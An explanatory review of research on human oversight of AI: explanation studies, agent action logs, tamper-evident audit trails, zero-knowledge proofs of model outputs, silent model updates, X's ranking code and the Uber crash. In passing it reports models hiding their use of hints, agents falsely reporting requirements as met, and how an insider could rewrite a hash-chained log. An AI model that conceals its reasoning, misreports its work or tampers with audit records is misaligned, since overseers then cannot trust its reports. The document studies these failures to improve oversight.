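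Moral questions are a hard test because participants couldn't look up an answer, and they got no practice because each saw only one case. Still, the result is worrying because Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning models produced without tampering. The omissions in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where models used a hint without mentioning it, would be even harder to catch, because a reader who doesn't know about the hint has no reason to think anything is missing.

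### Citations and action logs

What people say about trust can differ from what they do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. They rated its answers more trustworthy when it gave citations and less trustworthy when the citations were random. The study did not measure whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer about academic papers to its evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the language model less, but the researchers found no significant change in how much they relied on it.

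AI agents carry out tasks such as browsing websites and filling in forms. Their action logs are part of the operating record and give an overseer much more to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of such logs, each with twelve employees of a large technology company.

In the first experiment, participants worked with an agent that showed its plan, every action and regular screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, though the evidence was visible to all of them. Another saw that the agent had not used the official website and said,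 "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study compared three summaries of the log. People recognised 39% of wrong results from a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% from a text with links to screenshots, and 65% from a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so this comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, and when the plan is sensible, people can miss a mistake in carrying it out.

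For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log. People who correctly identified a wrong result took about 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%. Participants who wrongly accepted a result were also more confident with the new design, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one. This may be because the checklist relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

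This suggests that an operating log should separate what the agent reported from what another program confirmed, because readers can't be expected to tell them apart.

### Whether people can check for themselves

Much of the disagreement between these experiments is due to differences in whether participants could check the answer without the explanation. Lim and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite an argument by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. Kim and colleagues' links let anyone who clicked on them do so. Highlighted words in a beer review give readers nothing new to check, because they already have the whole review.

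How well people judge answers depends partly on their expertise. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation. Those who could not solve the problem judged 47% correctly with the answer alone and 57% with arguments on both sides. The arguments gave some help to the people who most needed it, but left them far behind those who said they knew the solution.

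Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's choice improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong by 5% for the book reviews, but reduced it for the other two tasks. Most people could already see that the AI was wrong about those books, and they may have learned to rely on it less.

In the third study of agent logs, participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which probably narrowed the gap between the two designs. Doing the task oneself also removes much of the reason for having an agent, and several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

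*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with AI, distinguishes silent failures, which people find only if they decide to look, from visible ones, which clearly require someone to step in. Most of the experiments in this section asked participants directly whether an answer was right or the reasoning contained an error. Being asked makes people more attentive than an officer with two hundred refusals to confirm, so the results may well overstate how much people notice at work.

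### Is bad design to blame?

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments tested bad explanations. A page of unbroken text may fail because it is tiring to read, which would be a reason to improve the explanation rather than give up on explaining.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for this reply. They showed 125 people a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems, many with planted errors, and presented the same content in four formats. Participants' error detection rate was 73.5% with ordinary text, 80.6% when they could step through the text with the key numbers in colour, 82.5% when the solution looked like a short program, and 85.6% when it was a diagram. They were also slightly faster than with ordinary text. However, an adult can redo these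 sums, so the interfaces helped people with checks they could already make.

More structure in a model's reasoning does not always help people check it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six styles of reasoning on 50 people recruited through university classes. When a plain chain of thought contained a planted error, participants picked the right step 95.5% of the time, and they raised a false alarm on 7.7% of sound chains. For the most popular style, which set out a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Participants thought a style that divides the problem into smaller questions was the best for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms.

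The two studies are compatible because Zhou and colleagues changed only the presentation, while Lim and colleagues had the model write different reasoning for each style. Both show that design matters, and Lim and colleagues also show why a company can't choose a design by asking customers which they like.

So the reply is partly right. The designs that worked best pointed readers to something they could check, such as an odd flat or a number in a sum. But Bansal and colleagues had already tried both expert explanations and a version that argued for the alternative when the AI was unsure, and neither improved overall accuracy. Better design does not give people knowledge they lack, so a warning that the training data included only eleven similar borrowers would probably help a loan officer more than a clearer chart of the factors behind the 0.60.

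### Using an explanation to contest a decision

The refused applicant has a different task from the officer. She knows a lot about herself but almost nothing about the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that she could dispute a decision without understanding the model if she knew which fact counted against her.

This argument is sensible, but it is not an experimental result. None of the people in the experiments above had been refused anything. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) observes that researchers have studied contesting a decision much less than "recourse", in which a person accepts the decision and changes their own situation to get a better one next time. Researchers could test the argument directly by planting a mistake in some refused applicants' files, sending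 the applicants different explanations, and counting how many found the mistake and how many complained about one that wasn't there.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who received a wrong answer with no explanation or sources wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. Adding an explanation reduced this to 28%, although the answer was just as wrong. A plausible letter might similarly stop some loan applicants from complaining, although someone who badly needs a loan has more reason to persist than someone answering trivia questions.

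Even a clear explanation may not reveal the relevant kind of error. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. It points out that this could include the model's uncertainty, which is not really an explanation. An applicant whose data are all correct may need this kind of evidence more than a counterfactual.

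She also needs a way to prove her point and someone to hear it, and a better explanation provides neither. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists separate ways a challenge can fail, including when the person cannot verify the explanation and when no one is obliged to consider the evidence.

Recourse can also backfire. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) describes a mortgage applicant who changes jobs to earn more, then finds that she no longer qualifies because she has not been in the new job long enough. Similarly, if the bank tells the refused applicant that her income is too low, she might take a better-paid job that still leaves her in the low-income group and restarts her job history.

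### Reading a code of ethics

Principles are also supposed to influence the people who build systems. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the ACM's general code of ethics, which is separate from its statements on algorithms. The study asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what they would do in eleven situations, involving matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with a customer.

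The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the eleven situations, for students or professionals. One situation was based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected official tests and reduced the car's pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

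Groups of this size could easily miss a modest effect, such as a code that changed the mind of one developer in ten. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured only what the code's text added to that general message. Participants reported what they would do by choosing one of two actions or "unsure", and they may act differently with a manager waiting for the product. Evidence from other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two.

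Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would write the test-evading software, while students who did not mention the story were significantly more willing to. Perhaps a real case with real consequences persuades people more than a list of principles does. But students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so only an experiment that told the story to a random half of the class could show whether hearing it changes decisions.

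## Audit trails: designs and current platforms

Engineers can build most of an operating record, and part of an authority record, without solving the problem of explanation. Software can write entries automatically, and the methods for protecting them from tampering are older than current AI. An entry for the refused loan, with invented details, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
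| Time | 14 May, 10:32:07 |
| Input | Low income, short job history |
| Source of job history | Payroll database, start date 3 February |
| Model | Version 7, fingerprint 9c41... |
| Training data | Loans from 2015 to 2023, fingerprint e07b... |
| Output | 0.60 |
| Threshold | 0.40, in force since 1 March |
| Result | Loan refused |
| Reviewer | Officer 118, confirmed after 9 seconds |
| Approval of this version | Model risk committee, 20 February |

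The fingerprints are cryptographic hashes, short codes that change whenever a file changes. They identify the model more reliably than a name like "version 7", because someone could replace the file and keep the name. The entry records the source of the job history, so the applicant knows where to look for the wrong starting date. The recorded nine seconds make it harder to blame the officer for a decision she barely had time to read. The entry takes less than a kilobyte, so a million would fit on a memory stick.

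### How a hash chain works

Anyone who can edit this log could change the entry after the applicant complains. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous entry's fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it.

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy version is easier to check by hand. Suppose the log contains three risk estimates, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20, written as 10, 60 and 20. To get each fingerprint, multiply the previous one by 31, add the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from an agreed value of 1:

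- Entry one: 31 × 1 + 10 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 41.
- Entry two: 31 × 41 + 60 = 1,331, which leaves 70.
- Entry three: 31 × 70 + 20 = 2,190, which leaves 56.

An employee now changes the applicant's 0.60 to 0.90 so that the refusal looks better justified. A checker goes through the log and recomputes every fingerprint:

| Entry | Estimate now in the log | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint the checker computes |
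| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 0.90 (was 0.60) | 70 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 56 | 16 |

The checker reports that the first mismatch is at entry two. If the employee also replaces the 70 with a 3, entry two passes but entry three fails. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues uses this method with SHA-256, and its checker reports the number of entries examined and the location of the first mismatch.

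However, the employee could also replace the 56 with a 16, and the checker would find nothing wrong. Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild it from any point onwards, or delete the last entry, because the first two still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the trail, but this is only true if the auditor already has a copy of the latest fingerprint that the bank can't change.

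For stronger protection, they suggest digital signatures and storing fingerprints with an outside timestamping service. Signatures alone don't solve the problem, since a bank that holds the signing key can sign a rewritten log. Outside copies are more useful and can be simple. If the bank printed each entry's fingerprint on the refusal letter, the applicant could use the 70 on the letter to show that the log had changed.

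### False entries, missing entries and private ones

A perfect chain can still contain false entries. If the payroll database supplies the wrong starting date, the chain will preserve that date. It will also preserve the word "confirmed" even if the officer did not read the case.

A chain of fingerprints also cannot show that the log is complete. If an engineer applies an emergency fix and no software records it, the fingerprints before and after the gap will still match. To find missing entries, an auditor must compare the log with something outside it, such as the number of refusal letters the bank posted that month.

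The log also contains people's incomes and employment histories, which data protection law may require the bank to delete, but deleting an entry would break the chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the trail and storing the full data separately, with stricter access. The bank could then delete an application without breaking the chain.

A hash alone wouldn't hide an applicant's description in this example, because there are only four kinds of applicant and anyone could hash all four descriptions to see which one matched. To prevent this, the bank would have to mix a secret random number into each hash. Once the bank deletes the full record, the hash can still be used to verify a copy that someone else kept, but not to recover the data.

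### The ethical black box

Robots need a different kind of recorder, because an accident may depend on what the robot sensed and how it moved. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. They argued that investigators would need one to find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

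*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact directly with people. By then the project had built and tested several black boxes, including ones for the e-puck and MIRO robots, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. The draft requires each recorder to store the name and contact details of a responsible person, much as the EPSRC group wanted for every robot. But the fields for sensor readings, movements, decisions and the reasons for decisions are all optional.

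The suggested timing is also quite coarse, with movements and short-range sensors recorded every two seconds and camera images every ten. A robot moving at half a metre per second could travel a metre between entries. More frequent images would need more storage. Each image in the draft's example is 307,200 bytes, so recording one every ten seconds takes about 2.7 gigabytes a day. When the memory is full, the black box overwrites its oldest entries, so an investigator has to reach it soon after the accident.

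The draft specifies that each entry end with a non-cryptographic checksum. This will catch accidental damage but not a deliberate edit, because anyone who changes an entry can easily compute a matching checksum.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expected the black box to let an investigator find out exactly why a robot made a wrong decision, by recording the internal states of its ethical reasoning. That expectation is reasonable for a robot with a separate "ethical governor" whose rules people wrote. In the draft standard's example, a wheeled robot turns left and gives the reason "obstacle detected", which is informative because a person decided that obstacles should make it turn. A robot controlled by a neural network has no reason of this kind for the black box to record. The black box could store the network's activations, or a reason that other software produced afterwards,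 but its record would then be subject to all the doubts about post-hoc explanations.

### Approvals in the same log

Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail for language models covers the whole life of a system, from the choice of a base model to the handling of incidents, whereas a black box covers the recent behaviour of one machine. Software adds an entry whenever fine-tuning starts, a deployment finishes or someone changes the chatbot's instructions. People add entries for approvals, for waivers of the usual controls and for formal statements, such as one that the training data were properly licensed. Each entry made by a person records its owner, the reasons for it and what it applies to.

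Because the audit trail records human decisions and technical events in one sequence, software can check that they happened in the right order. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems could require an approval entry before any deployment entry. The bank with the mortgage chatbot could then show whether someone had approved the instructions behind the bad advice before those instructions went live.

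Ojewale and colleagues accept that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not what caused what. Finding out why a customer got unsuitable advice would still require interviewing staff.

Ojewale and colleagues also propose a partial remedy for evidence split between organisations. A provider that won't share its log can publish a signed reference to an entry, along with the model's fingerprint and a few harmless details. The bank can then link its own records to the provider's without seeing the provider's records, and a regulator with access to both can check that they match. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but give no timings.

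### Five properties for auditing agents

AI agents do most of their work between deployments, when they query databases, call other services and hand tasks to other agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines five properties that a record must have before an auditor can soundly judge an agent's behaviour. In one example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email disclosing something it shouldn't.

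| Property | What the auditor needs to know | How a log can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened | It shows a database query but not what the agent asked for |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | It shows the email but not an earlier version that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | The rule requires approval, but the log has no field for it |
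| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It names the agent that called a service but not the one that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether to trust the record | Anyone with access to the database can edit it |

Policy checkability is the least obvious of these. Nian and colleagues point out that a rule can be kept, broken or impossible to decide. A log with no place to record approvals cannot show whether anyone approved an action, however many detailed entries it has. Before designing the log, an organisation should therefore write down the rules it will need to check.

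They also provide one of the few measurements of how much time such a record adds. Their tool, Aegis, intercepts each action before the agent carries it out, checks it against a set of rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also adds a signed entry to a hash chain. Across 1,000 actions, the checking and recording took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. Language models typically need between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions, which could become a nuisance when an agent takes many actions.

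Speed is therefore a poor excuse for not keeping records, though Nian and colleagues tested their own tool and didn't fully audit a deployed system. Aegis records which agent performed an action but not the full chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs conflict with the legal principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary. They mention redaction and encryption as possible remedies but don't test whether redacted logs would still be good enough for an audit.

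When logs are missing, one fallback is to have each agent hide a faint statistical signal in its choice of words. In one test, after all the agents' identifiers were removed from a text, this method scored between 21.5% and 24.5% for attributing it to the right agents, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. That might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too unreliable to establish who was responsible.

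### Proving an output without revealing the model

An outside auditor may have to check a model that the bank wants to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof allows one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, apply this to a lender with a confidential credit-risk model:

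1. The bank gives the auditor a fingerprint of the model, which commits it to one exact set of parameters.
2. They settle on an approved set of test applications, which gets a fingerprint too.
3. The bank's software rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, and runs it on an application.
4. The software produces a proof that the committed model turns this application into this output.
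5. The auditor checks the proof without ever seeing the parameters.

The proof can be much shorter than the calculation because the software encodes all the steps in a single polynomial. Changing even one step gives a different polynomial, and two different polynomials agree at relatively few points. The auditor can therefore detect a false step with near certainty by checking a few points that the bank couldn't choose in advance.

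Scaramuzza and colleagues timed proofs for a small neural network with about 7,800 parameters, using German credit data. Computing one output took 6.7 microseconds, and proving it took 0.74 seconds, about 110,000 times as long. The auditor needed 0.15 seconds to check the proof, which was about 21 kilobytes. These times are trivial for one disputed refusal. A bank with 10,000 applications a day would need about two hours of computing to prove the outputs for all of them.

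Faster methods offer weaker guarantees. With an even simpler model, proving one output in a hundred reduced the average time per output to about 5.7 milliseconds, but only a hash chain protected the other 99. Secure processors that confirm which software they are running can be nearly as fast as ordinary ones, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

A valid proof of compliance does not show that a decision was correct or fair. The proof would still be valid if a refusal was based on the wrong starting date, or if the model treated some group unfairly; the auditor would have to ask for a separate proof to check fairness. The proof also covers a version of the model with rounded numbers. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the rounding error at up to one part in a thousand, which would matter only to applicants whose scores are within about 0.0004 of the threshold.

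The more serious gap is that the proof covers the model the bank committed to, but the bank could use a different one for real customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues propose separate checks on the running service to close this gap. Requiring a proof for each disputed decision would also help, because the 0.60 in the applicant's letter would then have to match the committed model's output for her data.

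A regulator that can demand the model has little need for this method, since it can rerun the application. The method would be more useful to a consumer organisation or a court-appointed expert whom the bank doesn't trust with its secrets.

Language models are much harder to cover, but proof times are falling quickly. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token to produce a proof for a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer about mortgages would have taken 15 days. A year later, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that published systems took 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, or 10 seconds to seven and a half minutes for the same answer. The models and hardware differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

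*Sable* (2026) reports costs 40 to 64 times lower than an earlier system's, after adjusting for model size and number of tokens. Part of this reduction comes from a faster processor, and the proofs do not yet hide the model's parameters. Storage is less of a problem. In *NanoZK* (2026), the proof for each component of a layer stays below four kilobytes, however large the component is.

Researchers have also begun to apply such proofs to training, which could eventually let an outsider verify part of the development record. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that a check covering 512 tokens took 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the parameters took roughly another two minutes per billion parameters. But 512 tokens are a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model.

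### What platforms record by default

Few organisations will build an audit trail from scratch, so what they can reconstruct depends largely on what their software records by default. *From Traceability to Justifiability* surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms in August 2026. Twenty build and release ordinary software, and 27 serve AI models or run agents.

The survey checked whether platforms fingerprint everything that determines how a deployed system behaves: the model, its instructions, the tools it can use, the sources it looks things up in, and its settings. No platform does this by default. In the case that prompted the study, a company approved a release based on fourteen test records, none of which identified the system tested because that field was empty. A hash chain would not have solved this problem, since it preserves records as written and does not fill in missing information.

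Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms give each configuration a numbered version by default. This helps, but what a number refers to can change. Google's Vertex AI keeps fixed revisions of an agent, but they store the addresses of files rather than their contents. On Vercel, a deployment stays the same while a separate routing rule can change which model answers. Ollama comes closer to identifying the whole configuration, with a fingerprint that covers the model's parameters, prompt template and built-in instructions, though not the surrounding service. The paper also cites a study of the largest public collection of models, which found that 41% of changes to model parameters appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

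Approval records are more common for ordinary software than for AI. By default, 13 of the 20 software platforms record who approved a release and when, compared with 8 of the 27 AI platforms. The survey found no approval record for 14 of those 27, often because deploying is the only control. One platform's detailed deployment log is off by default, and no one can recover the entries for the period when it was off. Another overwrites the last editor's name each time an item is edited, so a later correction can erase the only name that might have been the approver's.

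Even when a company adopts better tools, outsiders may not be able to check the results. The same paper examined 15 public software projects that use signed statements to link a released file to the process that built it. Seven published releases with no built files attached, so there was nothing to check where the projects had promised the evidence. Of the seven projects the author could check, five had kept the promise in full.

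The survey has clear limits. Its single author used an AI model to grade each platform twice, with the second round blind to the first. For the AI platforms, the two rounds agreed on 78 of 108 grades, including 23 of the 27 for the fingerprint. The author read documentation but did not test the products, so a platform may record more or less than its documentation describes.

The result also reflects defaults, since a bank could write a short program to fingerprint its own instructions, settings and tool definitions. But it cannot fingerprint a model that runs on someone else's servers. The provider would have to publish a fingerprint, and the bank would need some way to confirm that this was the model answering its customers.

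### What investigators could recover from agent toolkits

The survey did not test whether an investigator could reconstruct a particular decision from the records that platforms do keep. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, tried this with six widely used sets of tools and conventions for building agents or recording what they do, including those of Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. He took one sample log for each and ran it through a program that looks for seven properties of a decision:

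| Property | Fully recoverable | Partly recoverable | Not recoverable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The action the agent took | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| What information it had | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| On whose behalf it acted | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| What it had permission to do | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Which policy applied | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| What state things were in afterwards | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The model's reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Two toolkits scored 85.7%, two scored 71.4% and two scored 42.9%, with half credit for properties that were partly recoverable. Logs with the same score can have quite different gaps. One of the two lowest-scoring logs lacked the applicable policy, the agent's permissions and the resulting state. The other had the permissions but not the identity of the person the agent was acting for.

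The scores are not a sound basis for choosing a toolkit. Solozobov worked alone, using his own list of properties and his own program, and the logs were invented examples that came with the program. Amazon's toolkit got full marks for policy because its example included a step naming "refund-policy-v3", and without that step it would have got none. A company's own logs could score higher or lower than these examples, depending on how carefully it configures its logging. Solozobov presents the study as a pilot, to be followed by one with 20 to 50 real logs for each toolkit.

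The reasoning is missing from all six because their logs contain no usable record of the model's deliberation before it acted. Storing the chain of thought would fill some of this gap, though there are doubts about how faithfully it reflects that deliberation. Recording the policy that applied is much easier because it takes only one more field. Before its next launch, a bank could find out which fields it needs by trying to fill in all seven properties for an old chatbot conversation from its logs.

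## Deployed systems: audits and investigations

People outside a company cannot read its logs and have to work with what it publishes, unless something goes so badly wrong that a court, regulator or public inquiry can demand more. Recent audits of language models and of the social network X show how much outsiders can learn from published material.

### When the name stays and the model changes

If a bank tests its mortgage chatbot in March and receives a complaint in June, the model's name may not show whether the March tests still apply. "GPT-5" names a product line, and the provider can change which model the name refers to. A name like "gpt-5-2025-08-07" refers to a snapshot, which is one fixed release.

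*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. Customers have been able to send requests to that name since May 2024. DeepSeek listed the releases in its release notes, so a careful customer could have kept track. A silent update is a change that materially affects users and that the provider does not disclose. It need not change the model's parameters. A new hidden instruction, a stricter safety filter or a rule that sends some questions to a different model could each change a chatbot's mortgage advice.

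Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions, about matters such as version names, change logs, retirement notices and safety reports. They used only public documents and ordinary customer access. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%, and the totals ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Some of the individual results are more informative than the total:

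| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Names that distinguish versions | 9 |
| Figures from safety tests | 7 |
| Documentation of how to stay on one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of which version each general name currently means | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to verify that the model served is the one tested | 0 |

The providers publish serious safety tests, but outsiders can't connect the results to the model that answers their questions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify the dated snapshots behind those names. Anthropic comes closest to making this connection possible, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 identifies a fixed version, but some of the report's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions,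 including some without safeguards. When a provider's server returns a version name with an answer, the customer has to trust the provider that the name is correct.

Eight of the nine providers keep a change log, but these logs mostly list new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing models behave.

Buying the same model from another company adds uncertainty. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Rounding a model's parameters to save memory can affect its answers. Together AI tells customers how far it has rounded a model's parameters, but Groq does not disclose this for the same model.

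Abraham and Bucknall argue that the link is missing because of a choice by the providers, not a technical limit. Their best evidence is Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. This shows that a provider could easily name the exact version it tested. It is weaker evidence about verification, which would still require a replay, a cryptographic proof or trust in Replicate.

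Outsiders could instead test the models repeatedly and watch for changes, but six of the nine providers have terms that might prevent this. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score, explicitly forbids benchmarking. The other five forbid using the service to build competing products, and it is less clear that this would stop an independent auditor.

One person assigned all the scores, though a co-author checked the evidence behind them. A low score means that public evidence is missing, not that a provider is hiding changes. The study did not measure how often silent updates happen. The zero in the last row is more robust than the mean because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for a counterexample.

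Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a provider must disclose a change. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require new safety tests, a measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documents, and any change to a component such as a filter or hidden instruction would be logged. These rules are more precise than the AI Act's "significant" change, although their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. A provider could also avoid the requirement to update documents by keeping answers to the fixed prompts steady while other answers changed.

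### Following a post back through X's code

X has gone further than most companies by publishing much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" timeline. When X made the first release in 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, promised that outsiders could work out with reasonable accuracy what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the second major release, from September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines.

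They worked backwards from the finished timeline, tracing each decision to the source of its information until they either found the origin in the published code or reached a source outside it. At each step, they also checked whether the live system could reach the code they were reading, because releases often contain old code that is no longer used.

Take a reply by someone who pays for X's blue checkmark, which the system may show to a person who does not follow them. The audit sorts the parts of the system that handle such posts into four levels:

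- Fully inspectable. A rule drops every post older than 48 hours, and both the rule and the number are in the code.
- Dependent on hidden settings. The code multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow its author, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves 56% of the original. But these are default values, and X can use others in the live system.
- Interface only. A model called Navi predicts how likely the reader is to like the post, answer it and so on, 15 predictions in all. The code calls Navi but does not contain it.
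- Opaque. The code refers by name to a table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes to readers, but gives no hint of how a post gets into it.

The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. The release includes 30 weights, all with a default of 0, so every post would score 0 with the published values. A reader can see that X rewards some kinds of engagement but not which ones.

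Bekavac and Mayer found 13 of these dead ends, where running code depends on something outside the release. In several, the release doesn't show where a piece of information came from. The gold and grey checkmarks arrive from another service, with no record of who assigned them. The labels that Grok, X's language model, attaches to posts come from a store of saved results. The release contains neither Grok's instructions nor any definition of "spam", "slop" or "low quality". If Grok wrongly labels a post as spam, the filter that removes it will still work as written, just as the bank's credit model correctly processed a wrong starting date.

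One Grok label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for statistics, and nothing in the released ranking code uses it. But the code can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user saw. That logging is off by default, and outsiders can't tell whether X has turned it on or what the company does with the results.

The audit avoided some mistakes by checking which code the live system could reach. In 2023 the code multiplied paying users' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts have since been removed or remain only in code that no longer runs, although Navi still receives the author's checkmark status and may use it. The audit also found 36 references to missing settings that looked like further dead ends but belonged to abandoned code.

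The audit covers one release of X's code. Nobody outside X can confirm that the live service runs the published code, and Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the rewritten version that X published in January 2026. Their results are most useful alongside studies of what users see. Twitter's own researchers found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries, but such a finding does not show whether the cause is the choice of candidate posts, the weights or something else. The audit shows where to look for the cause and which documents to request.

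The EU's Digital Services Act may help with audits, because it gives approved researchers access to non-public data from very large platforms. The act doesn't mention source code, so it is uncertain whether researchers can demand it. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act without having to trace any ranking decisions. The fine was partly for misleading users about what the blue checkmark means and partly for failings in researchers' access to data.

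### The Uber test car

Official investigators can get evidence that X's auditors could not. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what its system had detected:

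| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, classified her as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It changed to "unknown", partly in the car's path, and the system planned to steer around her |
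| 1.2 | It changed back to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, the car began to slow and an alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its sensors first detected Herzberg about 110 metres away, which was far enough to stop. But each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly treated a moving person as a new, stationary object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard at false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

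Engineers could describe these design decisions, so the NTSB did not need to find out why a learned classifier had mistaken a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Investigators can explain a great deal from good logs and a description of the design, even when part of the system is opaque. They would have explained less in this case if only the classifier had failed.

The operating record was therefore excellent, and included video of the operator looking down at her phone. Investigators also obtained enough of the development record to explain the delay. The authority record was weaker. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. It had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators losing concentration.

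The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which had settled privately with Herzberg's family. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

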